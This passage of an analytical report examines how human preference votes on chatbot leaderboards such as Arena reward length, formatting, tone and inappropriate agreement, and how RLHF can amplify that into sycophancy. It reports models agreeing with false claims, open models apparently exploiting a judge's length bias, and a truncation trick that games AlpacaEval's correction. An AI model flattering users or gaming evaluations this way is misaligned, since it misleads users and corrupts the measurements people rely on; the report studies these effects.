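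The margin also rises with the stakes, from 7.8 points when a mistake would do little harm to 16.3 when it could do a lot. It is unclear whether this counts against the reassuring reading. Agreement matters most where errors are most dangerous, but these figures are not split by validity, and many of the high-stakes claims may be correct. Talking someone out of a correct medical decision is harmful too. In HH-RLHF the margin falls with the stakes, from 12.5 points to 2.9.

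The two yes-or-no flags address the question more directly because they take validity into account. In 10.9% of Arena battles, only the preferred answer showed inappropriate agreement, and in 8.8% only the other answer did, a gap the study gives as +2.0 points. When exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, it won 55% of the time. Inappropriate pushback had a much larger effect. Only the preferred answer showed it in 2.2% of battles, and only the other answer did in 6.3%, so when exactly one answer wrongly challenged the user, it won 26% of the time.

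Arena voters thus slightly reward undeserved agreement and heavily punish undeserved correction. Some of that punishment is fair, since an answer that rejects a true claim is bad. But a developer who wanted votes would have reason to make a model agree when in doubt.

### Earlier studies of preference data

The idea that human feedback rewards sycophancy goes back to older data and models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They used a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these comparisons, in the same form as Arena's but with features in place of chatbots. It correctly predicted 71% of choices on pairs not used to fit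 it, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same dataset.

With the other features equal, any single feature changed the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning. The regression included both features, so the effect of matching the user's beliefs doesn't come simply from truthful answers agreeing with users who are right, at least as far as GPT-4 could judge truthfulness. The later Meta study also considers whether each claim is valid, and includes Arena votes as well as crowdworkers' votes.

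In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image and examine three forms of it in preference data. Validation means offering emotional support, such as telling users that their feelings are normal. Indirectness means making suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. Framing means accepting a question's assumptions without challenging them. GPT-4o judged whether each answer did these things and matched the majority of three human annotators on 83% to 88% of test examples, depending on the form.

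Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for personal advice from three datasets (the appendix's counts add up to 1,404). Validation appeared in 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones, and indirectness appeared in 58% of preferred answers and 54% of rejected ones. Framing showed no significant difference. For two of the datasets, they compared the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one, which probably makes the gaps wider than they would be in ordinary votes.

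They also examined 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from its "helpful" part and half from its "harmless" part, and the results differed sharply between the two. In the helpful half, 79% of preferred answers accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones. In the harmless half, the figures were 31% and 49%, probably because many of the preferred answers there are refusals. Preferred answers were also less indirect than rejected ones in the helpful half, but more indirect in the harmless half. The overall figures are misleading because they combine these opposite results: preferred answers were more indirect (47% against 41%) and very slightly more validating (5% against 4%), again with no difference in framing.

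Arena votes are probably closer to the helpful half, since visitors mostly want their request fulfilled. The clearest pattern in that half is that people favour answers that work within the question as asked. This isn't necessarily sycophancy, because accepting the premise of a request for a cake recipe is good service. Unlike the Meta grader, the three measures don't check whether the user was right.

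The gaps in the advice data are also small compared with the difference in behaviour they might explain. On a separate set of advice questions, chatbots gave emotional validation in 72% of their answers, while people did so in 22% of theirs. If a preference gap of about 5 points explains much of that difference, something in training must have amplified the preference.

### What training can do with a small margin

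Developers commonly train chatbots on comparisons like these through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model that tends to give preferred answers higher scores, then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. The reward model often uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a number for each answer instead of each chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a small bias larger.

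In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the optimisation: the larger it is, the further the chatbot may move from its starting point. Suppose, to keep things simple, that all answers agreeing with a false claim earn the same reward, and that all answers correcting it earn d less. Then

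odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βd)

The Arena flags give a rough value for d. Answers with inappropriate agreement won 10.9 battles for every 8.8 they lost, so d is ln(10.9 / 8.8), or about 0.21. A chatbot that initially agrees with 20% of false claims would end up agreeing with 24% at β = 1, 42% at β = 5 and 68% at β = 10. These values of β are illustrative, and the example assumes that the whole gap is a reward for agreeing. But it shows how a preference that barely affects single votes could change a chatbot a great deal, because training pushes in the same direction on every prompt.

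Training does not always amplify sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues show that little changes if the chatbot is already almost certain to correct the claim, since there are hardly any agreeing answers to promote. If corrections receive higher rewards on average, light training makes the chatbot less sycophantic, although stronger training can reverse this when a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high rewards. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and predicted which way behaviour drifted.

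Evidence from a production system is mixed. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic chatbot. That reward model was trained partly on human judgments. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because agreement was only one of several things it rewarded. In another test, they generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen answers were less truthful than those chosen by a version of the reward model prompted to favour truth. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 also points to short-term user feedback as a source of sycophancy.

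Preference data can change this behaviour when the signal is strong. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on pairs in which the preferred answer gave emotional validation only where people had done so. Before training, the model validated users on the advice questions 59 percentage points more often than people did. After training, it did so 12 points less often than people did. But the preferred answer in these pairs always followed this rule, whereas on Arena an answer with undeserved agreement beats one without it only 55% of the time.

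Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested amplification with a much weaker signal. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from Arena and HH-RLHF, and a language model scored its answers against written criteria. Some criteria emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and others emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the value agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained against it. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points.

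That growth supports the idea that training amplifies a bias in the scores, though the final gap of 3 points is small. The researchers had also picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and with 20 random values the effect went in both directions. More importantly, the scores came from a language model. The study examined the Arena votes but did not train a model on them, so it doesn't show what training on visitors' votes would do.

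## Measuring what length, formatting and tone are worth

An answer that agrees with the user may also be longer than the competing answer, and a raw win rate can't show which quality won the vote. LMSYS's August 2024 post *Does style matter?* addresses this by adding four style features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the answer's length in tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression then estimates each model's strength and how much each feature counts in the votes.

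### Turning two answers into one number

Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

d = (left − right) / (left + right)

If the left-hand answer has 520 tokens and the right-hand one has 500, d is 20 / 1,020, or 0.02. If they have 40 and 20 tokens, d is 20 / 60, or 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but readers will hardly notice the first, while the second makes one answer twice as long as the other. Dividing by the sum makes d depend only on the ratio of the two lengths. It reaches 0.5 when the left-hand answer is three times as long and can never exceed 1, so one very long answer can't dominate the fit. AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model picks the better answer, also limits extreme values, but it starts from the plain difference, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

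French voting data support using a ratio. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a public voting site run by the French government that works on the same principle as Arena. They measured length by the raw difference in tokens. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning in battles between shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds in battles between longer ones. Extra tokens seem to matter much less when an answer is already long, and d accounts for this.

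The formula works less well for formatting. An answer with one bold phrase and an answer with thirty both get d = 1 when compared with an answer that has none. The coefficient for bold text therefore can't show whether voters dislike too much of it.

LMSYS then standardises d by subtracting its average over all battles and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. The result, z, puts the four features on one scale, and the regression becomes

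P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_left − b_right + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

The two b's are the model coefficients, as before, and each g is a style coefficient. When the two answers have the same form, the z's are close to zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. When the same two models meet many times, each writes the longer answer in some battles, and the length coefficient measures how the votes shift when it does. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression had no coefficients for model strength, and 11.0% higher odds when it did. More than half of the apparent advantage of bold text therefore came from which models use it.

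### The coefficients of August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features and again with only the three formatting features. The points are the coefficients multiplied by 400 / ln 10, the same factor that turns model coefficients into Arena scores.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four together | Points | Coefficient, length left out | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – | – |
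| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 | 19 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 | 8 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 | 10 |

The conversion is correct only if the style coefficients are natural logarithms of odds. If they were base-10 logarithms, as in chess ratings, the length coefficient of 0.249 would be worth 100 points. LMSYS's formula implies natural logarithms, and so does the version in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applied Arena's method to its own votes.

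If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56%. This 6-point advantage is modest in a single battle, since an ethical refusal lowers the expected win rate by about 35 percentage points. But a model refuses only a few prompts, and it can write at length in every battle. A model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer would gain 43 rating points, about six times the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

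An increase of one standard deviation in bold text adds only 3 points, for an expected win rate of 50.5%. An answer that is ahead by one standard deviation on all four features gains 56 points, more than three quarters of them from length. LMSYS gives no error margins, so it is unclear whether the effects of lists, headers and bold text really differ.

LMSYS doesn't give the standard deviation of d, so it is also unclear how much longer an answer must be to gain the 43 points. If the standard deviation was about a third, the answer would have to be twice as long as the other, and if it was a half, three times as long. Since only the difference in length between the two answers counts, a model gains nothing from writing long answers when its opponents' answers are just as long.

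### Why formatting matters less beside length

When length is left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. This happens because formatted answers also tend to be long, so the formatting coefficients then include some of the effect of length.

An approximate rule for omitted variables shows how strong this link must be:

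coefficient without length ≈ coefficient with length + length coefficient × extra length that goes with the feature

For lists, 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32. So with the models and the other formatting held equal, an answer with one standard deviation more lists was also longer by about a third of a standard deviation. The same sum gives 0.15 for bold text and 0.08 for headers. (The rule is exact for linear regression and only roughly right for a logistic one.)

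Leaving out the formatting features instead raises the length coefficient only slightly, from 0.249 to 0.267. Longer answers are also more formatted, but the formatting coefficients are so small that omitting them adds little to the length coefficient.

This makes length the better predictor of Arena votes, but it doesn't establish how much each type of formatting matters. Zilinskas and colleagues found the same overlap between features on their French site, but the features ranked differently. Lists were associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning when they were the only formatting feature in the regression, and 6.6% higher odds when the others were included. Once the researchers added length and measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure fell to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. The figure for bold text also fell, but it was still 11.0%. Bold was the strongest formatting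 feature on the French site and the weakest on Arena. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that their data can't cleanly separate features that usually appear together, and the same caution should apply to Arena's three small coefficients.

A single coefficient also averages over very different tasks. On the French site, code blocks made almost no difference overall, but they were associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. These task figures are tentative because keyword rules sorted the prompts and nobody had checked the sorting.

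The length coefficient has a similar problem, because length may be a proxy for something voters have good reason to want. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a reasoning question. An answer that works through the steps is longer than one that only states the result, and it may well be better. The regression controls for each model's average strength, but not for the quality of each answer. If a model writes more when it knows more, its longer answers will win more often even if no voter cares about length.

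Refusals probably also contribute to the length coefficient. They are short and usually lose, so battles between a refusal and a full answer count as evidence for length unless the regression also controls for refusals. LMSYS suggests words typical of refusals as a possible extra feature, but they aren't among the four features it used. Refusals can't explain the whole coefficient, though, since Pasch found an advantage for longer answers even with the type of answer held constant.

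*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbot answers, also finds a separate association between length and ratings. After controlling for the prompt, the model and the answer's position, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusal or disclaimer wording with 2.14 fewer. As on Arena, length had the largest association with people's judgments. None of these studies shows how padding an answer without improving it would affect those judgments.

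### Tone and emojis

By early 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, a difference the four features did not measure. LMArena's April 2025 post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* therefore added emoji count and the tone of the answer to the regression, an extension called sentiment control.

Tone can't be counted by a simple program as emojis can, so LMArena had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, read each conversation and assign the chatbot's side one of five tones. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. "Negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and "very negative" meant strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic. The model was instructed to ignore the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the subject itself. LMArena's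 post gives an example of each tone but doesn't report how often the model's labels matched those of human readers.

| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient with them left out | Raw win rate against a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.029 | +0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | +0.015 | +0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
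| Very negative | −0.003 | +0.001 | 54% |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 | – |

Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone, with a coefficient worth less than one Arena point. Voters may still respond to emojis, because enthusiastic answers probably contain most of them and the regression may attribute their effect to tone. Opposite preferences may also cancel out in the average. On the French site, emojis were associated with 11.5% higher odds of winning on writing requests and made no clear difference on requests for an explanation.

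The tone coefficients are also small. Every answer has exactly one tone, so only the differences between coefficients are meaningful. The gap between very positive and neutral is 0.0285 + 0.0258, or 0.054, which is equivalent to about 9 points, or an expected win rate of 51%.

In the raw table, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a much larger gap of 98 points. Most of the difference between 98 and 9 probably comes from differences between the models. The raw table pools all battles, so it compares models that write enthusiastically with models that don't. If newer models were both better and more cheerful, cheerful answers would win often even if voters didn't care about cheerfulness. The regression attributes that part of the advantage to the models' own coefficients.

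Length and formatting explain another part of the gap between very positive and neutral answers. The gap was 0.088, or 15 points, when LMArena's regression included tone and emojis but left out length and formatting. Adding those back cut the gap by more than a third, evidently because very positive answers are also longer or more formatted.

The units may be a third reason. The post doesn't state how the tone labels were scaled. If they were standardised like the other features, a coefficient gives the effect of one standard deviation, and changing an answer's tone shifts a rare label by several standard deviations. If one answer in twenty were very positive and half were neutral, the same coefficients would make the gap between the two tones about 22 points, or a 53% win rate. The gap would be more than twice the simpler estimate, but the win rate would still be far below 64%.

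### The success of very negative answers

Very negative answers do better than we would expect if voters simply liked warmth. In the raw table, they beat negative answers 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Adjusting for models, length and formatting doesn't restore the expected order, because negative answers have the lowest of the five tone coefficients, while the coefficient for very negative answers is close to zero.

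The 65% win rate is unlikely to be due to chance, although very negative answers must be rare. LMArena doesn't report the number of battles, but it gives the win rate as 0.647845. That figure requires at least 337 battles if draws count as half a win, or at least 673 if draws are excluded. Even with 337 independent battles, the sampling error would be only about 5 percentage points either way.

The examples in LMArena's post suggest a better explanation. The very negative example answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It says, bluntly but correctly, that this never happened, that nobody can move a country, and that the question is nonsense. The negative example answers a riddle about a girl with three brothers who each have two sisters. It first tells the user that part of the question was unnecessary, then concludes that the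 girl has seven sisters, when she has one.

Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they show how the labels may mix tone with substance. Voters have reason to like both a flat rejection of a false premise and an insult that the user asked for. The first counts as very negative, and the second presumably does too, since the labeller ignores what the user wrote. The milder label probably includes grudging answers and perhaps some refusals, which lose for other reasons. Separating these cases would require comparing the tone labels with what users asked for and whether the answers were correct.

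The result also fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Arena voters strongly penalize undeserved correction. Voters may object less to harshness than to being scolded in an answer that is wrong.

### Has the length advantage shrunk?

The figures so far describe models of 2024 and early 2025. Developers have since had time to respond to style control, and voters have had time to tire of long answers, so the coefficients could have changed. The following fits all use Arena's method and include length together with formatting:

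| Votes | Length coefficient | 95% interval | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, August 2024 | 0.249 | – | 43 |
| Arena, April 2025, with tone and emojis | 0.238 | – | 41 |
| *RSI Arena*, first round, 795 votes, autumn 2026 | 0.169 | −0.036 to 0.370 | 29 |
| *RSI Arena*, second round, 1,096 votes, autumn 2026 | 0.394 | 0.242 to 0.559 | 68 |

The length coefficient fell only slightly between August 2024 and April 2025, and the drop may only reflect the extra features. LMArena describes the style coefficients for votes from April to July 2025 as "fairly stable" over time. These results show no sign of a decline up to mid-2025.

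Arena has published little on the subject since then, and its changelog, which runs to late October 2026, lists no new style coefficients. In August 2025 Arena noted there that style has different effects in battles whose answers draw on web searches, and that it had gone back to the ordinary regression on the leaderboard for those battles. The 43 points therefore apply to ordinary chat, not to every use of a chatbot.

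The newest figures come from a much smaller site. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model. Visitors to a research conference and people online then compared these chatbots with one another and with a version that the chip maker NVIDIA had trained. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when the two lengths were within a factor of 1.2, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other answer. As with tone, the raw rate may overstate the effect of length, because the models with the shortest answers may also have been weaker.

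After adjustment, the length coefficient is lower than Arena's 0.249 in the first round and higher in the second. Both intervals contain Arena's value, the second only barely, so these votes don't show a change in either direction. The list coefficients, 0.294 and 0.222, are far above Arena's 0.031, and both intervals lie entirely above it. Bold text was worth 39 points in the first round and nothing in the second. The chatbots were unusual, and some wrote very short answers, so it would be rash to conclude that Arena's visitors now care more about lists.

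Liu (2026) took the roughly 98,000 usable battles from the 140,000 or so that LMArena released in 2025 and tried to predict the winners with a regression on 11 features of the text. The regression did not include the models' identities. Word count was the strongest predictor, and bullet points counted slightly against an answer. A simple sycophancy score made no detectable difference, though such a surface measure can easily miss implicit agreement.

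Word count mattered much less between closely matched models, with its coefficient falling from 0.58 to 0.14 in battles where the two models' overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. In unequal battles, the stronger model often writes more, so a regression without model coefficients attributes some of the effect of that strength to length. Neither coefficient can be compared with Arena's 0.249, because Liu used different features and a different scale. But the drop suggests that length decides fewer battles at the top of the leaderboard than a raw count of wins by longer answers would imply.

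Liu's measures of style and model strength miss most of what decides a battle between evenly matched models, so the conclusion that formatting decides the winner goes too far. Given one win and one loss picked at random from such battles, the style features rank the win higher 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure of model strength does so only 53% of the time, but that is because the models were chosen to be almost equally strong.

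A stable coefficient would not by itself show that length matters as much as it did, because its unit can change. Arena standardises length over the battles in the data, so the coefficient measures the effect of a typical length difference at the time. If models' responses are now closer in length, one standard deviation is a smaller ratio than in 2024, and the same 0.249 would mean that voters react more strongly to a given ratio. Comparing periods therefore requires the standard deviation of d for each period as well as the coefficient.

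Outside researchers can calculate both for votes from 2025. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program that computes the leaderboard, includes a worked example of style control. Researchers would need a newer release of votes to cover the models of late 2026.

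## Correcting a ranking for style

The regression that measures the effects of length and formatting also gives each model a second score with those effects removed. This score estimates how the model would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

### What a corrected score estimates

For two models, the correction is roughly a subtraction:

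corrected lead = raw lead − (400 / ln 10) × (g₁ × average z₁ + … + g₄ × average z₄)

Each g is the coefficient for one style feature, and each average z is the number of standard deviations by which one model's answers typically exceed the other's on that feature.

Suppose model A wins 55% of its battles against model B. Its raw lead is ln(0.55 / 0.45) × 174, or 35 points. Suppose also that A's answer is one standard deviation longer every time but otherwise formatted the same way. With the 2024 length coefficient of 0.249, the extra length accounts for 43 points, so after correction A trails B by about 8 points. If both models wrote answers of the same length, A would be expected to win only 49% of the battles.

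A still wins 55% of the battles that visitors see. The corrected score estimates how A would do if both answers had a similar style, which rarely happens, so it poorly predicts which answer people will choose when each model writes in its usual way.

The 0.249 comes from battles between all the models on the site. It could not be estimated from the battles between A and B alone, because A's answer is always longer there and the effect of its length can't be separated from the effect of its quality. Applying the 0.249 to A assumes that extra length helps A as much as it helps the average model.

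### Rank changes in 2024 and 2025

LMSYS published the overall ranking of August 2024 with three versions of the correction. These are some of the models it affected most, along with the leader:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
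| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models tied for 6th place before the correction, and afterwards they ranged from 4th to 18th. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, the small, cheap models from OpenAI and xAI, fell the furthest of the five. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, rose six places. The changes were similar on hard prompts, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

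Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a correction of a few dozen points could move a model past several others. Arena also allowed ties in its 2024 ranks but now gives every model its own place, so a move of five places then is not comparable with one today.

LMSYS introduced the correction by asking why Claude ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". The corrected ranking fits that experience better, but this is weak support for the method, because the people who thought highly of Claude may have used it for different work than the average visitor did. It would be stronger evidence if the corrected ranking agreed better than the raw one with results on tests that have known right answers.

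In April 2025, LMArena added emojis and tone to its style control. Compared with the uncorrected ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. Tone was probably not the main reason, since its coefficients were small compared with the one for length. Style control had also lowered Grok-3's rank before tone was added. In a copy of the early-2025 leaderboard hosted on Hugging Face, Grok-3 is first without style control and third with it.

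### What Arena shows now

The text ranking on Arena's site now appears to be style-controlled by default, though the best evidence is indirect. When Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary regression in August 2025, it gave a reason specific to search, which implies that other leaderboards kept style control. A 2026 complaint also suggests this. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that a model in the site's top ten was missing from Arena's public dataset, and an Arena staff member then updated the data.

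Arena's changelog doesn't say when style control became the default for text. The changelog begins in July 2025, so the switch probably came earlier. LMArena's May 2025 relaunch announcement lists style control as a feature but not as the default, so early summer 2025 is the most likely time.

Readers of the leaderboard could easily miss the style correction. Arena's help page from March 2026 explains the rank, the rank spread and the score, but not style control. Arena's dataset of past and present rankings has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. The other leaderboards, including those for web development, images and video, have only one version.

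Comparing the late-2026 text rankings with and without style control would show how much style still matters among the leading models. The small gaps between their scores already suggest that style could change the order at the top. In November 2026 the leader was 7 points ahead of the runner-up, which at the 2024 coefficient is the effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation of length. If those scores are style-controlled and the leader's answers were shorter than the runner-up's by that amount, the two would be level in the uncorrected ranking. A difference of 0.8 standard deviations would cancel the leader's 34-point margin over the fifteenth model.

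### Confounder or mediator

LMSYS calls length a confounder. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that corrected an automatic test for length, treats length as an unwanted mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so ignoring it leads to a wrong estimate. A mediator is a step between the cause and the outcome, so adjusting for it changes the question rather than removing an error.

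Suppose a visitor asks for a proof that the square root of two is irrational. Model A writes out every step, model B sketches the idea in two lines, and the visitor votes for A. When estimating how much better A does than B, length is a mediator, because A tends to write longer answers and may win votes because of their length. Length can't be a confounder here because it doesn't affect which models the site picks.

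If the question is instead how many votes an answer gains from length alone, the completeness of the proof is a confounder, because it makes the answer both longer and better. A regression that includes token count but no measure of completeness will attribute the whole advantage to length.

The correction involves both questions. It is meant to remove the part of A's success that comes through length, which requires an estimate of the effect of length by itself. The site's random choice of models helps answer the first question but not the second, because the length of a response depends on the model and isn't assigned at random.

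### When the correction is too large or too small

If part of the length coefficient reflects fuller content, the correction removes points that a model deserves for content. If only half of the 0.249 is a pure length effect, the right deduction for model A is 22 points rather than 43, and after the correction A leads B by 13 points instead of trailing by 8. A falls behind B only if more than about four fifths of the coefficient is a pure length effect, and the observational data can't show that share.

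The risk of over-correction is greatest for tasks where a good answer must be long, such as proofs, programs and detailed plans. Arena's method deducts the same amount for extra length whether a model has spelled out a derivation or repeated its conclusion. A separate coefficient for each type of task would help, but the problem would remain within each type, since some proofs need more steps than others.

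The correction is too small when voters like an answer for a quality the regression leaves out. Flattery needs few extra words and no headers, so a model that tells users what they want to hear will keep most of the votes it gains this way, even in a style-controlled ranking. Sentiment control would catch some flattery, but not an answer that agrees with a false claim in a neutral tone, like the Meta study's example about vaccines and autism.

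Style control also changes developers' incentives. Making every answer longer brings no advantage on average, because the regression subtracts the gain from extra length. More flattery still helps, so if developers respond to the ranking, they may shift their effort from padding to kinds of appeal that are harder to count.

The choice of features can also change a model's rank by several places. Claude 3 Opus ranks 14th when the correction is for length alone, 8th for formatting alone, and 10th for both. Correcting for formatting alone has such a large effect because the formatting coefficients then include some of the effect of length. Correcting for both is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle which other features belong in the regression.

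LMSYS mentions the possibility of adding refusal wording to the features it controls for, which would give cautious models back many of the points they lose by refusing. Someone who wants to compare how capable models are when they do answer might welcome that, but for someone who needed the refused task done, the refusal was the substance of the answer. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

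### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, the test that Dubois and colleagues corrected, uses 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers. A model's win rate is the judge's probability of choosing its answer, averaged over all the instructions. The judge favoured long answers, so developers could raise a model's win rate by making it wordier.

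The correction fits the judge's preferences with

P(tested model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + ψ × γ))

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the opponent, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The function tanh levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. In the last term, γ measures how hard the instruction is for the opponent, and ψ measures how strongly that affects the tested model's chances. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions.

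Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each. Separate coefficients avoid the assumption that length helps every model equally, but they make a trick possible. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. All the bad answers were then short, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. Its win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of entries that didn't use the trick. The trick should have much less effect on Arena, because one model's battles can barely change a coefficient fitted on hundreds of models.

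The researchers also varied the length of answers by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. Correction narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1, a weaker model, still gained 5 percentage points from the request for detail. The correction may have been incomplete, or the detailed answers may have contained more of what the judge was looking for.

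Among the leading models, win rates rose most for older versions of GPT-4, which wrote short answers. The June 2023 version went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Several open models trained on preference data fell 8 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena did not introduce style control until later that year, so the benchmark moved closer to human votes that themselves rewarded length. The improvement is therefore not evidence that human votes need the same correction. The most likely explanation is that the language model judge overvalued length far more than people did,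 so ignoring length matched people's preferences better than the judge's uncorrected verdicts did.

### SEAL Showdown and loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that the data company runs inside its own chat application. Occasionally, a user in the middle of a conversation sees two anonymous answers, one from their current model and one from a challenger. Scale fits a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for the current model, since it may have an advantage in continuing its own conversation. Arena's May 2026 correction addresses a similar problem, where a model comes from the same developer as the one that wrote the earlier turns.

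The style features are the differences between the two answers in token count, number of Markdown formatting elements and loading time. Arena uses ratios instead of plain differences. If extra tokens matter less in long answers, as they did in the French votes, plain differences will correct too much in some battles and too little in others.

Scale's rank changes show how differently the three controls work:

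| Model | Uncorrected rank | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The correction lowered the two Gemini models because they wrote the longest answers. Formatting mattered most for OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text through the interface that Scale used. Scale chose not to instruct o3 to format its answers. Correcting for formatting is easy to justify in this case because the disadvantage came partly from the test's set-up and is weak evidence about the model.

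Loading time is harder to justify as a style feature. Slower answers tended to win, and Scale AI suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though it adds that the cause may be something it did not measure. One possible cause is the reasoning that some models do before answering. This reasoning makes the thinking versions of Claude slow, and Scale found that they beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove some of the benefit of reasoning from their scores.

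A longer answer takes longer to load, so controlling for loading time alone also partly controls for length. That probably explains why the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 drops to seventh when loading time is the only control but only to third with all three controls.

### Should style count?

The case for leaving style in the score is that style affects how useful an answer is to its reader. A clear list can make instructions easier to follow, and a beginner may need a longer explanation. Someone choosing a chatbot for colleagues who won't customize it is also choosing its usual length and layout. The uncorrected score is the better guide for that decision, because style control removes part of what the buyer wants to know.

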